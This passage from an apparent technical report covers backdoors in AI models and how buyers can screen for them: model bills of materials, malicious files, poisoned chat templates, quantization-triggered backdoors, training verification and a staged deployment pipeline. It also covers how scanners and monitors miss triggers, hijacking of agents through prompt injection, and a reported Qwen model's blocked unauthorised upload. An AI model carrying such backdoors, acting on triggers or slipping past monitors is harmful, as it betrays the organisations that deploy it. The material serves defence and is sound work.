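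Public model pages rarely contain enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. Only 39% named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The tool found no training information for any model, though this may partly be due to limits on what it could extract.

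Even a complete list relies on its author to enter accurate information. In a proposal for an internet standard, Sharif writes that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's origins with no cryptographic check that the record is true. The proposal would have each party sign a record of its own stage, from training data to the model's answers, and refer to the signed record of the previous stage. A signed statement could still be false, but it would be possible to identify who made it.

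### Scanning files for malicious code

The main malware risk in model files comes from pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads a file. Safer formats exist, but *PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of pickle models were still rising. Publishers who switch to a safer format often leave the pickle version in the same repository.

File scanners look for dangerous instructions without running the file. Hugging Face runs several and displays the most severe verdict. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that scanners often disagree, so this is a sensible policy. A newer scanner, *DITTO* (2026), caught all 92 malicious models in its developers' test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to about 3% of similar attacks, and its miss rate on new kinds of attack is unknown.

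Scanners can also miss poisoned chat templates. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that such templates passed the automated scans on the largest platform for open-weight models. A better scanner could catch them, but it would still not find a backdoor in the weights.

### Thompson's compiler

The classic argument against relying on inspection is older than modern machine learning. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. He built it up in stages:

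1. He changed the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
2. He added a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both changes whenever someone compiled it.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it and restored the original source code.

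From then on, the installed compiler put both changes into every new copy of itself. The source code was clean, so a reviewer could read every line of the compiler and the password program without finding anything. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the argument to AI models. In the closest parallel, a supplier fine-tunes a base model that already has a backdoor. The supplier's code and data may be clean, so a buyer who inspects both will find nothing, but the backdoor can survive the fine-tuning, as it did in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. The buyer therefore has to trust everyone who contributed to the model or to any model it was derived from.

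Models are harder to check for backdoors than compilers, for two reasons. Semgrep notes that an expert can work out what a compiled program does by analysing its instructions, but nobody can do this for a large model's weights. Compilers can also be checked with a test that, according to a reader's note on Thompson's lecture, comes from a later PhD dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and checks that the output matches the suspect exactly. This works because compilers without a backdoor can produce identical output from the same source. Retraining a model usually doesn't produce identical weights, because small differences in how hardware rounds numbers accumulate.

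### Checking a record of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces checks that tolerate these differences. The supplier gives a verifier its training data, code and settings, and the checkpoints it saved during training. The verifier then tests whether the declared data could have produced those checkpoints.

The most direct test is to repeat one segment of the training. Starting from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, the verifier trains on the declared data, obtains its own checkpoint V, and computes

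error = 2‖V − Wᵢ‖ / (‖V − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖).

If V and Wᵢ are 1 unit apart and each is 20 units from the starting point, the error is 0.05. The verifier compares this error with the errors that hardware differences alone produce.

Repeating every segment would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test. A model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. For an example d and checkpoint W, they measure

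M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d.

M should jump at the checkpoint that follows training on d. If the supplier invented the checkpoints, the jump is missing. Running this test on 1% of the data took about 1.3% of the original training compute. The demonstration used language models with up to one billion weights.

The checks are not proofs, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. A verifier cannot test whether the model memorised examples that the supplier never declared. Repeating a segment of the training can expose undeclared data, but the team's main training run had 18 segments, so a verifier who repeated one at random would have a 1 in 18 chance of choosing the one with the added data. A large addition makes the weights change unusually fast, which shows the verifier which segment to repeat, but a few hundred poisoned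 documents probably would not. The supplier could also make a small change to the weights that the tests would miss.

Even with a perfect proof, the buyer would still have to screen the declared data for poison.

### Who chose the random numbers

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the examples. The 2022 white-box backdoor depends on the supplier replacing such numbers with others that only look random. An accurate record of the training does not prevent this. For example, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme in which the supplier enters the details of its training into a tree of hashes, signs the hash at the top, and reveals parts of the tree on request. If the supplier tampered with the random numbers before entering them, the record would still match the training.

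Choi and colleagues derive the random numbers from the data. With H as a hash function, ∘ for joining strings together, and d₁, d₂ and so on as the training examples, the starting value is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r).

A public program turns s into the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of one example changes both completely. The team introduced this rule to stop suppliers from inventing a false history for a finished model, but it should also prevent the 2022 attack. The supplier can choose only r, a 32-bit number, which gives it about 4.3 billion options for each dataset. At the sizes the theorem covers, none of these is likely to produce the hidden pattern by chance. The buyer could remove even this choice by supplying r.

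### Proofs by cryptography and by hardware

A supplier that wants to keep its data and weights secret could give a zero-knowledge proof of its training steps, but this takes too much computation to be practical for large models. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training.

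*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier. At that rate, proving the 18,000 training steps of Choi and colleagues' small language model would take more than six months, and each of those steps involved far more computation than a step for the image classifier.

Liang and colleagues certify only how well a finished model does on texts that the auditor chooses after the supplier has committed to the model. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. But the proof does not cover the training steps and, like other accuracy certificates, does not rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger.

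Attested hardware is a more practical option. Some processors can run a program in a protected region that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A supplier could run its training program this way and include hashes of the data and the resulting weights in the report. If the program also generated the random numbers used in training, the buyer could check the code that did so. *Atlas* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 models took less than 10% longer in protected regions than outside them.

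*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the buyer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that the report covers the program's state when it starts, so an attacker who exploits a bug later could swap the weights without changing the report. Their system checks the program's writes to memory as it runs, except writes to local variables. They tested it on small models answering requests. On average, decision trees took 1.07 times as long with the checks as without them, and small neural networks took 2.13 times as long. They have not shown that the system works for training a large language model.

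### The version tested and the version that runs

Evidence about a model applies only to the exact version that someone tested or signed, and buyers often run a different one. A common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes the file's hash, so the original signature no longer covers the file.

Quantization can also change behaviour that ordinary quality tests don't measure. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six language models, none of them tampered with. In nine versions, answer quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

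An attacker can exploit the same effect. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that an audit of the original model alone cannot rule out a backdoor in its compressed version. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that compression weakened backdoor defences but left the backdoors working. A buyer therefore has to repeat the tests after compression, and cannot assume that a scanner will work as well as it did on the original.

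Some model compression can be repeated exactly. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) describes work by Liu and Tsai on whether outsiders can recreate published compressed files bit for bit from the originals. An exact match would link the compressed file to a signed original, but the buyer would still need to test how the compressed model behaves.

Loading an adapter, replacing the chat template or changing the system prompt can alter a model's answers without changing the weights file or its hash. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) and CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) showed that a backdoor can also depend on the hardware, so identical files can behave differently on two machines.

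A buyer who uses a hosted model has no file to hash. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit which found that a third of the hosted Llama services it examined deviated from the published weights. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), honest hosts also choose their own system prompts and sampling settings, usually without documenting them. These choices make it hard to tell from the answers alone whether a host has substituted another model. If the bank's supplier hosts the classifier, the bank cannot be sure that the version it tested in March is the one used for loan decisions in June.

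### Provenance or inspection

Semgrep argues that the industry should focus on provenance and independent auditors, because nobody can reliably find backdoors by examining a model. The theorems on undetectable backdoors support that premise for the models they cover. Semgrep wants suppliers to let outsiders check their data, filters and training stages.

Few suppliers disclose their training data. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, 61% of the lists named no datasets, and a name is much less than the full record that Choi and colleagues' method needs. One exception is EleutherAI, which published the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, so Choi and colleagues could test their method on them. But a malicious supplier has good reason to withhold its data, and someone who edits a coding model anonymously is unlikely to provide any records.

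Even if the developer disclosed its entire web crawl, an auditor could miss the poisoned documents in it. Provenance can rule out some ways of planting a backdoor, such as tampering with the random numbers, and limit the number of people who could have planted one. The software company could already download the signed original of its coding model and fine-tune it itself, so that it no longer has to trust the stranger. It would still have to trust the original developer, whose training data it cannot see. The bank is better placed, because it can make access to the loan records and the training run a condition of the purchase.

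## What a deployment pipeline should include

Provenance checks, tests and treatments each rule out only some backdoors, so a buyer has to combine them and decide in advance which results will stop a release. Laws, standards and official evaluations offer some guidance, but they leave most of these choices to the buyer.

### Laws, standards and official evaluations

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems it classes as high-risk to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The system's instructions must also state its accuracy, but a backdoored model can be very accurate on ordinary inputs. Article 15 doesn't require anyone to prove that a system has no backdoor.

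Article 15 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws. The earlier date covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so it matters to the bank. If the bank's supplier puts its classifier on the market before that date, the rules will generally cover the classifier only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

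While the law was still a draft, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2023), acknowledged that methods for securing AI models have limits. It argued that a system may still comply if measures outside the model reduce the risk enough, but that some high-risk systems based on new technologies may be unable to comply.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the standards body ETSI, became a European standard in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Organisations that follow it must rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use, and must justify in writing why they chose a poorly documented model. ETSI also warns that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after an organisation applies controls.

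Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning*, voluntary guidance published by NIST in the US. They point out that scanning model files for conventional vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain risks, but finding a poisoned model requires new methods. They suggest treating every model as an untrusted part of a larger system. They don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because it depends on the use, so each buyer has to set its own.

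NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates foreign models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Trump administration wants CAISI to help assess adversaries' AI systems for security problems, including "the possibility of backdoors". CAISI's published evaluations have mostly measured other things:

- For three DeepSeek models, it measured performance, cost, political content and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
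- For GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, resistance to hijacking and refusal of dangerous requests. It lists no test for backdoors.
- For Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI tested skills in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. A joint British and American study of its successor, the UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concentrated on cybersecurity.

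None of these laws, standards or evaluations requires or provides proof that a model has no backdoor. A good result from CAISI is useful evidence about a model's ordinary behaviour and its resistance to known attacks, but a buyer should not treat it as a clean backdoor scan.

In the TrojAI programme's recommendations, Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before they go into critical systems. They also recommend careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filtering during use, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring, since no single safeguard is enough. Microsoft gives similar advice and adds that no complex system can guarantee that every risk has been eliminated. A certification body could therefore certify that a model passed certain tests, but not that it is free of backdoors.

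### A pipeline for the edited coding model

Suppose the software company wants to run the edited coding model on its own servers, where it would read files and run commands for 200 developers. The table lists the stages the model should go through.

| Stage | Evidence it yields | Backdoors it misses | Result that stops release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rating | The worst the agent could do with its permissions | All, since it examines the use and not the model | A worst case the company can't accept or limit |
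| Intake | Where the files came from and whether they contain malware | Any in the weights | Malware, unexplained files, or no good reason to use this version |
| Functional tests | How the model behaves on ordinary tasks | Any whose trigger the tasks don't contain | An unauthorised action, or much worse results than the original |
| Adversarial tests | How hard it is to make the agent misbehave | Triggers the search can't reach, payloads the testers don't recognise | A repeatable attack that the agent's permissions don't contain |
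| Scanning and comparison with the base | Candidate triggers, and what the editing changed | Unfamiliar kinds, and any already in the base | A candidate that produces a harmful payload on new prompts |
| Cleaning (optional) | Whether the treatment removes a planted test backdoor | Any that resist the treatment better than the test backdoor | The test backdoor survives, or the model loses too much skill |
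| Tests of the final build | Whether the version for release behaves like the one tested | The same kinds as the earlier tests | A new failure, or a file that doesn't match the record |
| Limited release | Behaviour on real work, with few users exposed | Any that the attacker saves for later | An attempt to exceed permissions |
| Monitoring | A record of what the agent did | Payloads that look like normal work | Suspicious activity, which suspends use until someone explains it |
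| Retesting | Whether the earlier evidence still applies | The same kinds as the repeated tests | Failure of any repeated test |

The order saves money because the cheap early stages can end the process before the company pays for the expensive ones. It also means the company applies any treatment before testing the version that developers will use.

### Rating the harm and checking the files

The harm rating starts from the assumption that the model is hostile. A coding agent with a developer's full permissions could copy passwords and customer data, or add a weakness to software the company sells. It also reads web pages and code written by strangers, so an attacker would have many ways to deliver a trigger.

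The company should then ask whether it needs this version. ETSI gives the lack of any other supplier as one possible reason for using a poorly documented model. If the signed original would do the job after some fine-tuning, the company should reject the stranger's version now. Suppose instead that the original refuses too many legitimate security tasks, and the company decides to continue.

Staff should download the files to an isolated machine, record their hashes, scan them for malware and convert the weights to a format that can't run code. They should also replace the downloaded chat template with the one from the signed original, which removes any instructions hidden in the template. These steps would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

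### Functional and adversarial tests

Published results for the original model don't cover the edited one. CAISI, for example, did not test models with their built-in safeguards removed. The company should therefore run both models on the same past tasks, inside an isolated copy of its systems. If the edited model completes 3,000 tasks without an unauthorised action, the rule of three puts the rate of such actions on similar tasks below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

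Testers are more likely to set off a backdoor if they repeat some of the tasks with one condition changed. They can move the clock forward, change the user's name, rename the project or tell the agent that nobody is supervising it. An attacker targeting the company might use one of its project names as a trigger, so the tests should include all of those names. These tests can find a backdoor that depends on one of these conditions, but would probably miss one that requires several at once.

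Some payloads are easy to recognise, such as an attempt to contact an unknown server. Insecure code is harder to recognise as a payload because even good models write some. The testers can automatically scan the code from both models for security weaknesses and compare the results. If the edited model writes insecure code noticeably more often under one condition, they should investigate that condition even if no single piece of code looks malicious.

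For adversarial testing, the company could copy CAISI's tests for agent hijacking (also called indirect prompt injection). In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, the testers began with 31 published attacks. For each model and type of attack, they chose the attack that worked best on practice scenarios, then measured its success on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. A program then developed attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood fewer rounds of these than the closed US models.

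If tests show that an attacker can take control of a coding agent through a web page, its model is too dangerous to deploy with broad permissions, even if it has no backdoor.

Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve. ETSI recommends using independent testers, and the company can check their skill by giving them several copies of the model, some with backdoors it planted. If the testers find four of five planted backdoors, their true detection rate for backdoors of that kind could still be as low as 34%. Planting more backdoors would give a better estimate, but only for the kinds the company thought to plant.

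### Scanning, comparison and cleaning

The company has the weights, so it can use several scanners. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the improvement did not always carry over to the holdout models. Combining scanners also produces more false alarms. If two scanners each wrongly flag 5% of clean models and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag about 10% of clean models.

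An attacker who can present a trigger many times may accept one that only works sometimes, and such a backdoor may be harder to find. The TrojAI testers took four detectors that had ranked one set of language models perfectly and ran them on models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. But this test included only 12 models, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

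When a scanner reports a candidate trigger, the testers should try it on new prompts with both the edited model and the original. If the trigger produces a harmful payload only in the edited model, the company should stop the release. If it works in both, the weakness came from the original, and the company needs to deal with it whether or not anyone planted it. If it works in neither, the report was probably a false alarm, which is common when backdoors are rare.

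Testers should not dismiss a candidate trigger just because it looks meaningless. In a competition on image classifiers, a TrojAI tool reconstructed triggers as pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time, but a strawberry only 17% and an apple 3%.

Comparing the model with its base should show whether the editing did more than the stranger advertised. Changes related to refusals are expected here, but an unexplained change related to passwords or network connections would justify further tests.

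Cleaning the model makes sense if these checks find nothing but the company still distrusts the supplier. The company should first plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model and see whether cleaning removes it. If the testers have already found a backdoor, the company should reject the model rather than clean it, because the model may contain others.

### The final build, release and retesting

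The final build includes everything that affects the agent's behaviour, such as the compressed weights, chat template, system prompt, serving software and tools. The company should repeat its tests on this combination, because compression can change a model's behaviour and make backdoor scanners less effective. CAISI similarly tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not noticeably reduced performance.

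A limited release then reduces the harm a backdoor can do before anyone notices. Suppose each developer makes 50 requests a day, a common trigger appears in one request in 10,000, and the company needs a week to recognise an attack. The backdoor would activate about seven times in that week if all 200 developers used the agent, but the chance of even one activation would be only about 16% if five developers used it. A limited release gives much less protection against an attacker who waits until everyone has the agent before sending the trigger.

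ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again. The buyer can match the amount of retesting to the change:

- New weights or a new adapter require every stage from intake onwards.
- A different compression method, serving program or type of processor requires the tests of the final build.
- A new system prompt or chat template requires the functional and adversarial tests.
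- A new tool or permission requires another harm rating, followed by tests of what the agent can now do.

The company should also rerun its tests when researchers publish a better scanner or attack, even if the model hasn't changed. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses only at a particular time. Keeping the exact files that passed the first tests lets the company scan them again.

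### Limiting the damage in use

Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing a system on the assumption that its model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. Limits based on this assumption don't depend on recognising a trigger, so they work against backdoors that every test missed.

ETSI requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs to do its job. The table applies this rule to the coding agent.

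| What a payload might do | Limit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steal passwords | Keep them out of the agent's workspace, and issue short-lived ones for single tasks | Misuse during the task |
| Send code to an outsider | Allow connections only to approved servers | Data hidden in requests to those servers |
| Delete or alter files | Give the agent a copy of one project | Loss of that task's work |
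| Add a weakness to the code | Require automated checks and human review before anyone accepts the change | Weaknesses that the checks and reviewers miss |

Network rules of this kind would block uploads like the one the Qwen model attempted at Cohere, which the test environment blocked. The weakness in the code is the hardest to prevent, because the agent's job is to write code and permissions cannot allow good code while blocking bad code.

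ETSI also requires operators to log system and user actions. For a coding agent, each entry should record the model version, the request, the command, the files it accessed and any network connection. The program that runs the agent's commands should write this log where the agent can't change it. The agent's description of its work can't replace this log, because a backdoor could make the agent leave out the payload.

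A company may use a second model to look for suspicious log entries. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a model can fail on the same inputs as the one it monitors. If both were built from the same poisoned base model, a trigger might affect both, so a monitor from an unrelated developer is safer.

ETSI recommends monitoring a model's internal states where this would help. In one TrojAI round, linear probes separated triggered from ordinary activity with a median AUC of 0.993, using the best layer for each backdoor. The average AUC was 0.998 for backdoors trained with the payload straight after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained with it at random later points. The probes were trained on examples of the trigger, which a company buying a model doesn't have. The company could train a probe on a backdoor it planted itself, but that probe might not detect one planted by someone else.

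Rollback means returning to a version the company has reason to trust. ETSI recommends being able to restore a "known good state" and requires organisations to test their recovery plans. Restoring the old model may take only minutes, but it does not recover stolen data or remove weaknesses from code that people have already accepted. The company would also have to cancel every password the agent could have seen and review its past changes. If the agent had made 300 changes a week for 12 weeks, that would be 3,600 changes, and staff might not know which ones to check unless the log recorded the model version.

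### When the model is available only through an API

Suppose the company can use the coding model only by sending requests through the supplier's API. It then cannot inspect the files, scan the weights, compare them with those of a base model or clean the model. Six stages of the pipeline remain: the harm rating, functional tests, adversarial tests, limited release, monitoring and retesting. The company may still be able to run a payload scanner such as BAIT.

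Tests through an API also give weaker evidence of how a model will behave later, because the supplier can change the model at any time. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and notes that testing the same model through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on security.

ETSI recommends that developers help customers evaluate changes, for example by offering early access and APIs with fixed version numbers. The company can regain some control by asking for both in its contract, along with notice before the developer withdraws any version. It can also send the same test requests every day and investigate if the answers change more than usual. This may reveal an unannounced update, but not a replacement that behaves differently only when a trigger is present.

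The limits on damage still work because the company controls the machines where the agent runs its commands. But the company may be unable to return to an earlier version that the supplier has withdrawn, so it needs a second model it has already tested.

### What changes for the bank

The bank's classifier has no tools and can't contact a server, so it can do harm only through its decisions. The adversarial testers can concentrate on valid applications and on the fields an applicant controls. An attack that requires changing a credit agency's record is less urgent than one anyone can carry out by filling in the form differently.

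The classifier is also small, and the bank is paying for it, so the bank can get stronger evidence. If the purchase contract gives it enough access, the bank can screen the loan records, choose the random numbers used in training, and ask for a proof that the classifier refuses every application with debts over a set limit. Ordinary trigger inversion is less useful, because the usual outlier test doesn't work with only two possible answers. If the bank stops trusting the classifier, training a replacement from checked records is better than trying to clean it.

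The bank can limit the damage from a backdoor with rules outside the classifier. For example, staff could review every loan above €20,000. An attacker who could otherwise steal a large sum with one application would then need many smaller loans, which gives the bank more chances to notice the fraud.

Monitoring is harder here than for the coding agent, because a fraudulent loan looks normal until the borrower stops paying. Suppose an attacker obtains ten loans of €20,000 a week. After eight weeks, the bank has lost €1.6 million, perhaps before the first missed payment. If staff also check a random 2% of approvals, they have an 80% chance of examining at least one of the 80 fraudulent loans in that time. The check helps only if they verify the applicant's details independently, since the application itself may look valid.

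A practical way for a bank to roll back is to return to manual decisions. This also fits Article 15, which lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a high-risk system robust.

### An example of a release statement

The people who approve a model should record exactly what they tested and what risk remains. The software company might write:

> **Coding agent, build 14: approved for a pilot**
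>
> This approval covers the compressed weights, chat template, system prompt and tools in the attached list of hashes. We ran 3,000 past tasks in an isolated copy of our systems and saw no unauthorised action. With 95% confidence, the rate is below 0.1% for tasks of the same kind. We also changed the date, user name, project name and level of supervision, one at a time, and found no harmful change in behaviour. Two scanners for fixed text triggers found no candidate that worked. Independent testers found four of the five backdoors we planted in copies of the model, and none in this build. A comparison with the original model showed changes related to refusals, which may hide other changes. We did not test combinations of conditions or triggers that depend on hardware. This build may contain a backdoor, because we can't rule out one in the original model and our scanners may miss triggers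 based on meaning. The agent can reach one project at a time and has no long-lived passwords, but if it adds a weakness to our code, our reviewers may miss it. Five developers may use this build until 31 March 2027. Any change to the files, prompt, tools or permissions ends this approval.

A reader who saw only "The model passed all security tests" couldn't tell whether any of those tests had included a trigger. The longer statement gives no overall probability of a backdoor, because that figure would depend mostly on a guess about what attackers do. If managers need a probability to make a decision, the company should label it as a judgement and keep it separate from the test results.

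ETSI requires operators to tell users about a system's limitations and the ways it may fail, and to share their justification for using a poorly documented model. A release statement can provide much of this information if the company gives it to the developers in the pilot as well as to managers.

### How much testing is worthwhile

The full pipeline would be excessive for many uses. A rough rule is that a test is worth paying for if

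p × s × D > C.

Here p is the chance that the model has a backdoor that someone will use against this buyer, s is the share of such backdoors the test would catch, D is the damage that catching one would prevent, and C is the cost of the test, including false alarms.

Suppose the software company estimates p at 2%, s at 50% and D at $2 million. The test is then worth up to $20,000. If it also has a 5% chance of rejecting a clean model that would cost $20,000 to replace, false alarms reduce that value by about $1,000.

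Suppose the company uses the same model only to suggest headlines for an internal newsletter. The model has no tools or network access, and an editor reads everything it writes. If the worst likely damage is $1,000, the same test is worth only $10, so the company can reasonably skip it. It should still check the files for malware, because loading a malicious file can compromise the computer, whatever the company uses the model for.

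By the same rule, companies should usually limit a model's permissions before paying for expensive tests. If the limits cut the coding agent's possible damage from $2 million to $200,000, the test is worth only $2,000. The limits also protect against backdoors the test would miss. All these figures are guesses, but a $20,000 test of the newsletter model would make sense only if the model were far more dangerous than the company thinks.

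A low rating applies only to the use the company assessed. If someone later lets the newsletter model read staff emails and send messages, it could do much more damage and should go back to the start of the pipeline.
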